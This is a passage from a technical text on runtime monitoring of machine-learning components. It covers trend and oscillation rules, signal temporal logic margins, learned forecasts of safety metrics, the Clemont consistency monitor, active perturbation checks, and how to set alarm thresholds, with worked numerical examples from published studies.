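None of these alarms shows whether the model is wrong. If the pressure in the tank is rising, the trend alarm is a correct warning about the tank, and the model is working well. To check the model, the monitor needs something to compare the output with. For a forecast, this becomes available after a delay. A pressure forecast for ten minutes ahead, for example, can be compared with the gauge reading ten minutes later. The engineer can then apply all three rules to the forecast error instead of the forecast.

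An estimate of remaining life should fall by one hour for every hour of steady use, so the estimate plus the hours run should stay roughly constant. If a model predicts 500 hours at the start, 490 after ten hours and 497 after twenty, the sums are 500, 500 and 517, a jump of 17 hours. Changes in the sum are easier to limit than changes in the raw estimate, which is supposed to fall.

### Window length, delay and false alarms

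A longer window averages out more noise but takes longer to respond to a change. If each output contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, the slope fitted to n outputs one minute apart has a standard error of

σ · √( 12 / (n(n² − 1)) ).

The next table shows the results of using four windows for the trend rule on the tank. The estimate crosses the limit between minutes 10 and 11, so an alarm at minute 2 or 4 that predicts a crossing within four minutes is false.

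| Outputs in window | Standard error of slope | False alarms (minute) | First correct alarm (minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41σ | 2, 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.71σ | none | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32σ | none | 9 |
| 8 | 0.15σ | none | 10 |

The two-output window treats each upward swing of the early oscillation as a trend. Eight outputs give a much steadier slope, but at minute 9 half of them still come from before the climb, and the alarm leaves only a minute to act. The three-output window looks ideal partly by luck. Its slope depends only on the first and last outputs, which are nearly equal when the estimate reverses every minute. With a slower oscillation, those two outputs could differ enough to look like a trend.

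A longer warning time H requires a similar compromise, either accepting more false alarms or using a longer window. Even if the pressure follows a straight line, noise in a five-output window gives the extrapolated value a standard error of 1.9σ four minutes ahead and 3.8σ ten minutes ahead.

The oscillation rule depends as much on δ, the smallest change that counts, as on the window. If a steady output has a little independent noise and δ is zero, 27% of five-output windows contain three reversals. Setting δ well above the noise nearly eliminates these false alarms. A longer window with a higher m would also reduce them, but would delay the alarm. A window that is too short misses slow oscillation. For example, an estimate that swings up for ten minutes and down for ten minutes never reverses more than once in five outputs.

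The delay matters most when the system moves quickly. At ten outputs a second, a five-output window spans 0.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 5.6 metres. A persistence filter after the rule would add more delay.

### Signal temporal logic and its margin

A rule in ordinary words can be ambiguous, like the flat-line test in the IOOS manual. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a temporal logic for numbers that change over time. It combines simple comparisons such as y < 10 with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators with time limits:

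- always[a, b] φ: φ holds at every moment from a to b time units from now
- eventually[a, b] φ: φ holds at one or more moments in that interval

The rule "the estimate stays below 10 bar from now until four minutes from now" becomes always[0, 4] (y < 10).

STL can also measure how far a signal is from breaking a rule. The literature calls this number "robustness", but "margin" is a clearer name because the number is unrelated to how well a model handles degraded inputs. The margin of y < c at one moment is c − y. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

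For the tank, the estimates at minutes 6 to 10 are 3.2, 2.6, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.5 bar below the limit. The smallest distance is 0.5 bar, so always[0, 4] (y < 10), evaluated from minute 6, has a margin of 0.5 bar. All five estimates could rise by any amount less than 0.5 bar without breaking the rule. Evaluated from minute 7, the window includes the estimate of 10.2 bar, so the margin is −0.2 bar. A negative margin means that the signal broke the rule, and its size is the largest overshoot.

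Rules can be nested. Suppose that whenever the estimate exceeds 9 bar, it must fall below 8 bar within three minutes:

always ( (y > 9) → eventually[0, 3] (y < 8) )

The arrow means "if … then". At minute 10 the estimate is 9.5 bar, so the condition applies. If the estimates at minutes 11, 12 and 13 are 10.2, 9.1 and 7.8 bar, the margins of y < 8 for minutes 10 to 13 are −1.5, −2.2, −1.1 and 0.2. The largest is 0.2, so the tank meets the deadline for minute 10 with 0.2 bar to spare. But the monitor can't establish this before minute 13.

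*Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a model of the system's dynamics to handle nested rules. Some rules never produce a verdict, such as "every request is sooner or later granted", an example from Montanari's (2025) slides on monitoring. A waiting request may still be granted, and a record in which every request was granted doesn't show that the next one will be. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because the monitor can raise an alarm if the deadline passes before the request is granted.

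Software such as *RTAMT* (2025) calculates STL margins while a system runs. The margin is useful for ranking near misses and warning before a signal breaks a rule. However, it depends on the single worst moment, so one noisy output can determine it. It also keeps the units of the signal. When a rule combines a pressure with a temperature, the smaller of 0.5 bar and 3 °C has no clear meaning until the engineer rescales both. Nor does the margin measure how likely the signal is to break the rule. A margin of 0.5 bar is comfortable for a tank whose pressure changes by 0.01 bar a minute, but not for this one.

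The trend and oscillation rules are awkward to write directly in STL, which has no operator for fitting a line or counting reversals. It is simpler to calculate the slope and the number of reversals in ordinary code and treat them as additional signals with their own limits.

### Temporal logics for detected objects

STL works on a fixed set of signals, whereas an object detector returns a list whose length changes from frame to frame. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that an engineer could create separate signals for the position, class and confidence of each object, but only for a fixed number of objects. Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic in 2018 to remove this limit. Its rules can refer to every object in a frame and compare an object's class or confidence at two different times.

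That logic cannot describe how regions overlap. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* adds this ability in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. One of its example rules requires the software to give every new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector broke the rule by relabeling a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame. If the rule is too strict, an engineer can instead require the correct class in at least four of every five frames.

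More expressive rules take more computation to check. The general form of the time variables in this logic makes checking PSPACE-hard, which means no efficient method is known for all rules. The software therefore supports a restricted form that it can check in polynomial time. The software works on stored recordings rather than live data. The tests measured its running time and found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets.

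Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their speed test live, in simulated scenes that included a cyclist on a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* measured accuracy instead, and its monitor's verdicts closely matched the true state of the task in several robot-manipulation environments. This result supports using temporal rules on learned representations, but it doesn't show how many of an object detector's errors such rules would catch.

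### Forecasting a safety metric with a neural network

Extrapolating a straight line gives a crude forecast. Suppose an aircraft on a runway is 3 metres from the centreline and drifting outwards at 1 metre a second. A linear fit predicts that it will reach a 5-metre limit in two seconds, although a working controller would normally steer it back. A forecaster trained on past runs can learn when the controller tends to succeed.

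In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) tested this idea on a simulated taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. One safety metric is the true distance from the centreline minus 5 metres, so a value of zero or more is a violation. This is the STL margin with its sign reversed. A second metric is the heading error minus 5 degrees.

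The forecaster receives recent values of the safety metric, recent outputs of the camera model, and facts about the scenario such as cloud cover and time of day. It predicts the metric for each of the next three seconds, a period chosen to match the minimum human reaction time. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest predicted value is zero or more.

Because the forecaster predicts a range of values, an engineer can choose how cautious the monitor should be. If the median forecast is −1.0 metres and the 95th percentile is +0.2 metres, a monitor that uses the 95th percentile raises an alarm, but one that uses the median does not.

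Sharifi and colleagues generated 1,996 aircraft runs, lasting 200 seconds on average, in a flight simulator. They also used 175 short episodes of a simulated car keeping to its lane, taken from an earlier study. They compared four neural forecasters, and one called the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the best overall at three seconds. These are its results:

| Safety limit | Percentile used | Precision | Recall |
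|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5 m from centreline | 50 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| | 95 | 0.967 | 0.997 |
| | 99.5 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| Aircraft, 5° heading error | 50 | 0.804 | 0.618 |
| | 95 | 0.515 | 0.815 |
| | 99.5 | 0.308 | 0.932 |
| Car, 5 m from lane centre | 50 | 0.880 | 0.627 |
| | 95 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| | 99.5 | 0.605 | 0.985 |

The recall of 1.000 is rounded. On average, the forecaster still missed about 17 violations and raised about 4,000 false alarms at that setting. For heading, catching 93% of violations meant that about seven in ten alarms were false.

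The centreline task was easier than its nearly perfect results suggest. In many runs the camera model mistook a line more than 5 metres to the side for the centreline, and the aircraft kept following it. The published counts imply about 49,000 true violations in the test data, or roughly 47 for each run that had any, so many of these aircraft must have spent much of the test period outside the limit. It is easy to predict that an aircraft already 6 metres off course will still be off course in three seconds, and a bound on its present distance from the centreline would predict this too.

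DeepAR, one of the other forecasters, did not use the camera model's outputs, but at the median it still reached a precision of 0.936 and a recall of 0.954 on the centreline limit. The recent values of the safety metric apparently contained most of the information it needed. Those values were exact in the simulator, whereas a real aircraft would have to measure its position by satellite or another independent sensor.

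Sharifi and colleagues also trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on the last 20%, so the results don't show how well the forecaster would do on a run it wasn't trained on. They compared the networks only with one another. Without scores for a present-value bound and a linear fit on the same data, we can't tell how much the learning added. The most informative comparison would count only violations that began while the aircraft was still inside the limit.

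Their tests of window length mostly match the simple calculations for the tank. Predicting twelve seconds ahead instead of three generally reduced accuracy. Using a longer history helped less than one might expect, except that three seconds was too little for forecasting the heading.

Three of the four forecasters, including the Temporal Fusion Transformer, took about 2 milliseconds per forecast. Sharifi and colleagues compare this with a 10-millisecond limit for the control software in a self-driving race series. But they ran the forecasters on a data-centre graphics processor, and a small onboard computer may be slower. A linear fit needs only a few dozen arithmetic operations.

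### Choosing between trend rules and learned forecasts

A linear trend rule needs no training data, and an engineer can check every alarm by hand. It suits quantities that change smoothly and depend on few factors, such as the temperature of a bearing with failing lubrication. If a controller pushes the quantity back from the limit, the rule will repeatedly predict crossings that never happen. A learned forecaster can account for the controller, but it needs many recorded failures, which usually have to come from a simulator. It can also itself fail on unfamiliar inputs.

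Some learned methods keep a hand-written rule and improve its warning. Aircraft alert systems, for example, meet strict certification requirements but can't show how close a flight is to an alert. *Continuous Alert Level Detection In Flight Data Time Series Using Machine Learning* describes a small network trained on real flight data to estimate that distance. For a rule with one known threshold, the STL margin gives the distance without training. A learned estimate is more useful when the alert logic is complicated or its details are unavailable.

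Another approach forecasts whether a signal will obey an STL rule and adds an allowance for the forecaster's errors. Cheng and colleagues describe a version in which a neural network predicts the next stretch of the signal, from which the margin by which it will obey the rule is calculated. Engineers first run the network on recorded runs that it did not train on, and measure how much each predicted margin exceeded the true one. Suppose they have 99 such runs and the 95th smallest excess is 0.8 bar. If the network later predicts a margin of 1.1 bar, the true margin is at least 0.3 bar with a probability of 95%. This technique, called conformal prediction, works even with a poor forecaster, but the larger allowance causes more alarms. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, and the 95% is an average over many runs, so the probability may be lower for dangerous ones.

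Learned forecasts can also predict anomalies that no written limit covers. *Abnormality Forecasting* (2024) trains a network to predict, from one window of sensor readings, which points in the next window will be abnormal. An anomaly at the start of the next window leaves almost no time to act, so a high detection score doesn't by itself show that the warnings come early enough to be useful.

Montanari suggests using failures to add new rules. Engineers can't specify every important property of a complex system in advance, so software would analyse the records from before each failure and learn new temporal formulas to monitor. An engineer could read such a formula and reject it if it made no physical sense, which is much harder to do with a forecasting network.

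## Rules that compare outputs on similar inputs

The flicker rule and the window rules compare successive outputs, but a monitor can also compare the outputs for similar inputs, however far apart in time they arrived. If a weld classifier passes a photograph on Monday and rejects an almost identical one on Thursday, at least one of the answers is probably wrong. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues turned this idea into a formal rule in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) and built a monitor for it, called Clemont.

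### The rule and its three versions

Let D be the model, d_X a distance between inputs and d_Z a distance between outputs. For two inputs x and x′, the rule is:

if d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

The engineer chooses the distances and the limits ε and δ. For a pressure forecast, d_Z can be the difference in bar. For class labels, it can be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, with δ set below 1 so that any change of class breaks the rule.

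Two common distances between inputs are the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference between corresponding values, and the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance. If two windows of three temperature readings differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 °C, their L∞ distance is 0.2 °C and their L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 °C.

For sensor data, the instrument's accuracy can be used to choose ε. Two readings of the same temperature from a thermometer accurate to 0.2 °C can differ by 0.4 °C, so a model that gives very different answers to readings within that distance is responding to measurement error. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe such errors as a constant offset plus an error that changes from moment to moment, each with its own limit. They call robustness a hyperproperty, meaning that it involves comparing several runs, whereas the temporal rules for the tank apply to one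 run at a time.

The rule has three versions, which differ in the pairs of inputs they cover. The local version fixes one input x and covers every possible x′ near it. The global version covers every possible pair. The runtime version covers only pairs among the inputs the model has received.

The local and global versions are properties of the model that engineers try to establish before deployment. According to Gupta and colleagues, formal verification usually fails for networks with more than 1,000 neurons. A monitor can check the runtime version for a model of any size, because that version describes a record of decisions.

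A model that satisfies the global version always satisfies the runtime version, but it can satisfy the runtime version without satisfying the global one. For example, if ε is 0.1 bar and a classifier receives pressures of 2, 5 and 8 bar, no two inputs are within ε of each other, so the record satisfies the runtime version whatever the classifier outputs.

Even a longer record with many close pairs and no conflicts can't prove that a model is robust. Gupta and colleagues prove this by taking any clean record and changing the model's answers on two neighbouring inputs that have not yet arrived. The changed model produces the same record but breaks the global rule. A single conflicting pair, however, is enough to prove that a model is not robust.

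The global version is too strict for most classifiers. If the correct label is "high" above 10 bar and "normal" below, readings of 9.99 and 10.01 bar should get different labels, so even a perfect classifier breaks the rule. The runtime version raises this false alarm only if two such readings arrive, which may be rare in most plants but happen every hour in one that runs close to 10 bar.

### How Clemont finds a conflict

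Clemont stores every input together with the model's output. When a new decision arrives, it searches the store for inputs within ε of the new input and selects those whose outputs differ from the new output by more than δ. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and returns them. Gupta and colleagues call these the witness set. Clemont then stores the new input and output.

Suppose a classifier labels a pump "normal" or "faulty" from its vibration and temperature, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The monitor uses the L∞ distance with ε = 0.5 and treats any two different labels as distant. It has stored four decisions when the classifier labels a new input, (4.2, 6.1), "faulty".

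| Stored decision | Vibration, temperature | Label | L∞ distance to new input | L2 distance to new input | Conflict (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 6.4 | Normal | 0.3 | 0.36 | Yes |
| B | 4.6, 5.9 | Faulty | 0.4 | 0.45 | No, same label |
| C | 4.3, 7.0 | Normal | 0.9 | 0.91 | No, too far away |
| D | 3.8, 5.7 | Normal | 0.4 | 0.57 | Yes |

The witness set contains A and D. With the L2 distance and the same ε, it would contain only A.

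The alarm doesn't show which label is wrong. A and D suggest that the new label is a mistake, but B is just as close as D and agrees with the new label. All the labels might be right if pumps start to fail around these values. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) advises auditors to check automated alerts before they treat them as evidence of degraded robustness. It also recommends logs that include the inputs, outputs and model version. A witness set supplies the inputs and outputs for both sides of the conflict.

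Like the other consistency rules, the monitor misses a mistake that the model makes every time, such as labelling every pump that has a certain fault as "normal".

### Searching a growing store

The simplest search compares the new input with every stored one. Its running time is proportional to d · n, where d is the number of values in each input and n is the number of stored inputs. A 32 × 32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values, so with 20,000 stored pictures the search needs about 61 million comparisons of single values.

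An index can reduce this work. A k-d tree repeatedly splits the input space in two, so a search can skip regions far from the new input. Search time then grows roughly with n^(1 − 1/d) instead of n, where d is the number of values in each input. For a million stored inputs, n^(1 − 1/d) is 1,000 when d is 2 but about 995,000 when d is 3,072, so the index saves almost no work in the second case. Sorting-based nearest neighbour (SNN) search gives each input a single key. If two inputs' keys differ by more than ε, their L2 distance is also more than ε, so the search can skip any stored input whose key is that far from the new input's. This does not work for the L∞ distance.

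Most indexes don't accept new entries, and rebuilding one after every decision would take too long. Clemont therefore keeps recent decisions in a short separate list, which it searches by brute force alongside the index. After τ decisions, it moves the list into the index and rebuilds the index.

The best τ minimizes the average time per decision spent on rebuilding and on searching the list. Suppose a rebuild takes 500 milliseconds and each entry on the list adds 0.001 milliseconds to a search. Rebuilding then takes 500/τ milliseconds per decision, and searching the list takes 0.0005τ milliseconds on average. The total is smallest at τ = 1,000, where it is 1 millisecond. If rebuilds happened every 100 or every 10,000 decisions, the total would be about 5 milliseconds. Rebuilds take longer as the store grows, so the best τ grows too.

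Gupta and colleagues also developed a method that needs no rebuilding. It divides every dimension into intervals of width ε, so each input falls in a box. A binary decision diagram, a compact data structure from hardware verification, records which boxes are occupied. For each new input, the monitor checks the input's box and the adjacent ones, and the search ends if all of them are empty.

In the pump example, the new input lies in the box from 4.0 to 4.5 and from 6.0 to 6.5. Decision A is in the same box and must therefore be within ε. C is two boxes away, so it is ruled out. B and D are in adjacent boxes, so the monitor must calculate their distances. The method works only for L∞. In a speed test on 10.5 million physics records, it was fastest when inputs had few values and ε was large. With thousands of pixels per input, it was the slowest.

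The L∞ distance also lets several processor threads share the search. Two inputs are close under this distance only if they are close in every value, so each thread can search some of the values, and the monitor keeps the stored inputs that all the threads found.

### Violation rates on altered images

Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont on photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and from ImageNet. For each dataset, they took the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness. They fed each classifier a sequence of images that included copies altered to change its answer. ε was 8/255 for CIFAR, which means that no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

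The violation-rate column in the published table has a percent sign in its heading, but the image rows contain values such as 0.948. Rows for tests on records about people contain values such as 55.4, which must be percentages. Readers can work out how to interpret the image rows from the accuracies that RobustBench and its PyPI page list for the same classifiers.

| Images | Classifier | Violation rate as printed | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered images | Difference (points) |
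|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Worst | 0.948 | 94.78% | 0% | 94.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 0.196 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst | 0.344 | 53.83% | 18.95% | 34.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Best | 0.316 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 |
| ImageNet | Worst | 0.767 | 76.52% | 0% | 76.52 |

The printed violation rates match the loss of accuracy if they are fractions, not percentages. The worst CIFAR-10 classifier has a printed rate of 0.948, which must mean 94.8% because the classifier failed on every altered image. The best ImageNet classifier has a printed rate of 0.186, or 18.6%, and the two RobustBench entries that match its description lose 19.7 and 19.9 points of accuracy.

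These fractions probably refer to pairs of an original image and its altered copy. Only the second image in a pair can raise an alarm, so alarms on 94.8% of all images would hardly be possible.

The match also shows a weakness of the violation rate as a measure of quality. The two CIFAR-100 classifiers have similar rates, 34.4% and 31.6%, although the better one is right on more than twice as many altered images, according to RobustBench. The worse one was often wrong on the original image too, and an unchanged wrong answer is not a violation. For the same reason, a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a rate of zero.

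These rates don't measure how often a deployed model would break the rule, because in ordinary use nobody inserts a nearly identical copy of each image. Even two frames from a fixed camera may not count as close. Suppose sensor noise has a standard deviation of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The difference between two frames then exceeds 8 in about 0.5% of values, or about 14 of the 3,072 values in a small picture. A single difference that large puts the frames more than ε apart. With a standard deviation of 1, almost every pair would be close. An engineer who uses the L∞ distance therefore needs to know how noisy the camera is.

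The search was fast on small pictures and slow on large ones. The table gives the average time per image and total memory that Gupta and colleagues reported. The last three rows come from a second set of tests, which compared images by content.

| Images | Stored by the end | Values per image | Brute force | k-d tree | Memory, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 20,000 | 3,072 | 3.7 ms | 6.1 ms | 2.2 GB |
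| CIFAR-100, pixels | 20,000 | 3,072 | 5.5 ms | 32 ms | 2.1 GB |
| ImageNet, pixels | 10,000 | 150,528 | 260 ms | 7,730 ms | 64 GB |
| CIFAR-10, content | 20,000 | 384 | 2.4 ms | 84 ms | 0.39 GB |
| CIFAR-100, content | 20,000 | 384 | 4.5 ms | 59 ms | 0.40 GB |
| ImageNet, content | 10,000 | 384 | 33 ms | 200 ms | 0.38 GB |

Gupta and colleagues write that brute force beat every other method in every category, but their table has an exception. With 16 threads, the k-d tree took 1.9 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 pixels, half as long as brute force.

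A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 10,000 in about 17 minutes. By then, comparing ImageNet-sized images pixel by pixel would fill 64 GB of memory and take longer than the 100 milliseconds between images. The monitor could delete old decisions, but it would then miss conflicts with them. Comparing outputs on similar inputs suits time-series models much better, since a window of 24 hourly readings has only 24 values.

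### Comparing images by content

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two scenes are similar. If a camera moves by a few pixels, the picture looks the same to a person, but many pixel values change by far more than 8. In their second set of tests, Gupta and colleagues therefore measured the distance between embeddings. The pretrained network DINOv2 turned each image into an embedding of 384 numbers, and two images counted as close if the L2 distance between their embeddings was at most 7.5 for CIFAR or 12.5 for ImageNet. The altered copies had ordinary corruptions, such as frost and fog, at several strengths.

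In most cases, except for changes in contrast, the violation rate fell as the corruption grew stronger. Gupta and colleagues suspect that strong corruption moved the embedding of the altered copy so far from the original that the pair no longer counted as close, so the rule no longer applied even if the labels differed. The lower rate does not mean that the classifiers coped better with thick fog than with thin fog.

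For example, suppose thin fog moves every CIFAR embedding by 5 and changes 10% of the labels, while thick fog moves every embedding by 9 and changes 60%. With ε = 7.5, the violation rate is 10% in thin fog and zero in thick fog, because the rule doesn't apply to embeddings that move farther than ε. An engineer who watched only the violation rate would conclude that the model had recovered when it had become unusable. A rule on brightness or contrast could still detect the fog.

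Raising ε to 9 would include those pairs again, but it would also include pairs of images that show different things and should have different labels. Limits on embedding distances are hard to set, and the two values of ε in these tests suggest that each collection needs its own limit.

The rule now depends on a second learned model. If DINOv2 places a cat and a small dog close together, their correct but different labels trigger a false alarm. If it places two photographs of one weld far apart because of a reflection, the monitor misses any conflict between their labels. DINOv2 may also be unreliable on images unlike those in its training data, such as medical scans. The monitor also has to run it on every image. The condition is still hand-written and easy to read, but an engineer can no longer verify the whole monitor by reading it.

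### Altering each input on purpose

Clemont is a passive monitor because it waits for similar inputs to arrive. An active monitor creates them by slightly shifting or brightening each input, or by adding a little noise to it. It then runs the model again on the altered copy and compares the two outputs. This method doesn't need to store past decisions and can raise an alarm on the first image, but it has to run the model at least twice for each input.

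Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) built *MarMot*, an active check for models that steer a vehicle along a lane. It alters the input image in five ways. Four of them (lower brightness, higher contrast, noise and blur) should leave the steering unchanged. The fifth mirrors the image, which should reverse the steering. If the model steers 0.20 to the right on the original and 0.05 to the left on the mirror image, the outputs disagree by 0.15, because the second should have been 0.20 to the left.

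MarMot smooths this score over several frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a limit based on the highest score in the training data. The altered images must be ones the model is meant to handle, or the score will be high even when nothing is wrong. Mirroring also assumes a camera in the middle of the vehicle and a task without a preferred side. It would not work for overtaking, which most traffic laws allow only on one side.

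Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on recordings from a small rover that followed a track marked with coloured tape, and from a driving simulator. They measured detection on recordings in which a fault eventually made the vehicle leave the track. To test for false alarms, they also recorded the rover with milder faults that it could handle. External faults included fog, digital noise and a flashlight pointed at the rover. To create internal faults, the researchers trained the driving model badly, for example by giving 15% or 20% of the training images random steering labels.

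| Vehicle | External faults detected | Internal faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rover | Up to 65% | Up to 100% |
| Simulated car | Up to 54% | Up to 88% |

The results for internal faults are more interesting because a badly trained model receives ordinary images, so no rule on brightness or blur can detect the problem. However, the faults were severe. On one of the rover's two tracks, the badly trained models drove off after 20 seconds on average. The percentages are also MarMot's best, and an engineer who has to choose one alteration in advance may get worse results.

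MarMot did as well as or better than three learned or statistical alternatives, including one that runs ten separately trained driving models. Each check requires one change to the image that takes little computation, and one more run of the driving model. A model with memory of earlier frames would need a second copy of that memory, so that the altered images don't affect the real steering.

### When an active check adds information

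A classifier already produces a confidence score, so an active check is worth its cost only if it reveals more than that score. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on natural and medical images. They applied six mild alterations to every image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. The share of alterations that left the label unchanged is S, and the average change in the highest class probability is D. Their consistency score is

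C = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · (1 − D).

If five of the six altered copies keep the label and the probability changes by 0.06 on average, then C = 0.5 · 0.83 + 0.5 · 0.94 ≈ 0.89. Robustness Metrics, a software library listed in the OECD catalogue, also defines stability in terms of the prediction and its probabilities under natural changes to the input.

On unaltered test images, the consistency score was worse than the classifier's own confidence at finding its mistakes. This was true on average for every model family across 201 evaluations. For one family, the AUROC difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the check took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

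Kalita and Singh explain the result with a short proof. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, and the class with the highest score wins. Call the winner's advantage over the runner-up its lead. An alteration can change the label only if it closes this lead, which requires

lead ≤ √2 · (size of the change in the raw scores),

where the size is the L2 distance between the scores before and after. For example, a lead of 2 disappears if the winner's score falls by 1 and the runner-up's rises by 1. The size of that change is √(1² + 1²) = √2, and √2 · √2 = 2, so this is the smallest change that can do it.

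Labels that change easily tend to have a small lead over the next label, and that lead is visible in the original output. Comparing outputs on similar inputs therefore adds information only if the output changes more for wrong answers than for right ones with the same lead. On unaltered images, the size of the change at a fixed lead barely predicted mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

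The check did help where the confidence score was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, consistency detected mistakes better than the lead did. It also separated ordinary images from ones crafted to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37 for confidence. But the benefit on noisy images did not extend to kinds of corruption that Kalita and Singh had not used to fit the method. Engineers should therefore test an active check on the kinds of degradation they expect in use.

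Some models also give wrong answers that hardly ever change when the input is mildly altered, so comparing the outputs would not expose these mistakes. Kalita and Singh found many such answers in classifiers of retinal scans, even after they retrained the whole network on such scans. They attribute about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy to a difference in how common each disease was in the training and test data.

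The same inequality gives a check that needs less computation and alters no images in use. Engineers first apply the six alterations to a set of calibration images, which need no labels, and record √2 times the largest change in the raw scores for each image. Conformal prediction, also used to add an allowance to forecasts of an STL margin, turns these values into a limit for a chosen error rate, for example 3.1 for an error rate of 5%. When a new image has a lead above 3.1, the monitor certifies that none of the six alterations would change its label. The probability that the monitor certifies an image whose label would change is at most 5%, as long as new images resemble the calibration images. The bound held in all 84 runs.

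A certified label may still be wrong, since the certificate concerns only the label's stability. But a monitor could save time by running the active check only on images without a certificate.

The two studies tested different kinds of models, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the value of active checks. A classifier produces a confidence score with no extra computation, and that score is hard for an active check to beat. A steering model that outputs only an angle has no such score, and neither do many forecasting models. For these models, a second run on an altered input may be the least compute-intensive way to check an output.

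For time series, an engineer can add noise or an offset within the sensor's accuracy, or stretch the signal slightly. *Augmented Contrastive Clustering with Uncertainty-Aware Prototyping for Time Series Test Time Adaptation* (2025) uses magnitude warping, which multiplies a window of readings by a smooth curve that stays close to one. This changes the peaks' heights slightly but keeps their order and timing. The paper's method combines the model's outputs on several such copies to adapt the model to new data, and it raises no alarms.

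There seem to be no published detection rates for active checks on time series, so an engineer would have to measure them on recorded faults. Choosing the expected output also takes more thought than with images. If every pressure reading in a window rises by 1%, a good forecast should rise by about 1% too, and a rule that required no change would raise a false alarm. The added computing time is easier to estimate. The forecasters that Sharifi and colleagues tested took about 2 milliseconds per run on a data-centre processor, so six altered copies would add about 12 milliseconds there if run one after another.

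## Setting thresholds, combining rules and responding to alarms

Suppose an engineer needs a lower limit on the mean brightness of images from a camera above a conveyor belt. According to the lamp's specifications, images should have a mean of at least 90. In the training data, 1% of images have a mean below 84. When the engineer darkens test images, the model's F1 score drops below the required level once the mean brightness reaches 62. An image with a mean of 75 is darker than the lamp should allow and darker than nearly all the training images, but the model can probably still handle it.

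A limit of 90 reveals a failing lamp early, so an engineer could use it to schedule maintenance. A limit of 84 picks out unusual images. A limit of 62 picks out images on which the model is likely to fail, so an engineer could use it to reject images.

### Where each kind of limit misleads

Limits based on physical or expert knowledge work best when a value can cross them only if something is broken, as with a reading outside an instrument's span. They need no data and cover faults that nobody has recorded. But the physically possible range is often much wider than the range the model can handle. The 19.6 °C spike in the harbour, for example, was well within physical limits. Expert limits can also be too strict, like the position and attitude limits for the runway detector.

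Setting a limit at a percentile of the training data fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. A limit at the 1st percentile flags about 1% of images like those in training, whether the model gets them right or wrong. Faulty training images can make the rule miss the same fault in use. If the lamp was off in 2% of the training images, the 1st percentile falls among the lamp-off images, and the rule accepts about half of such images in use. If the training data come from one summer, the rule may instead flag ordinary winter light.

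Small samples make the false-alarm rate uncertain. If an engineer sets a brightness limit at the darkest of 100 ordinary images, the expected false-alarm rate is about 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that many published guarantees hold only on average over all possible calibration sets, so they may not hold for the one set an engineer has.

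Of these limits, only the point where performance falls, which Kaakai and Raffi used for brightness in weld inspection, depends on the model's errors. It is unreliable when the faults in use differ from those in the test. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, testing 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats, including blur, brightening and unfamiliar classes. Limits worked best when tuned on ordinary images plus examples of the threat in the test. Monitors performed worse without those examples, and substituting examples of the other eight threats did not help. If engineers don't know which threats to expect, the results favour tuning on ordinary images alone.

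These monitors used scores from the classifiers' outputs or internal activity, so the results apply only indirectly to hand-written rules. Still, they suggest setting a separate limit for each degradation the engineer expects, instead of setting one limit from a mixture of everything that could go wrong.

Dang and colleagues also found that choosing the limit with the highest F1 score can produce a monitor that rejects every image, as happened in 116 of 864 experiments. If the model is wrong on 90% of the tuning images, a monitor that rejects every image has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95. A safer score is the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts, which is zero if the monitor rejects every image.

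### Dark and blurred at the same time

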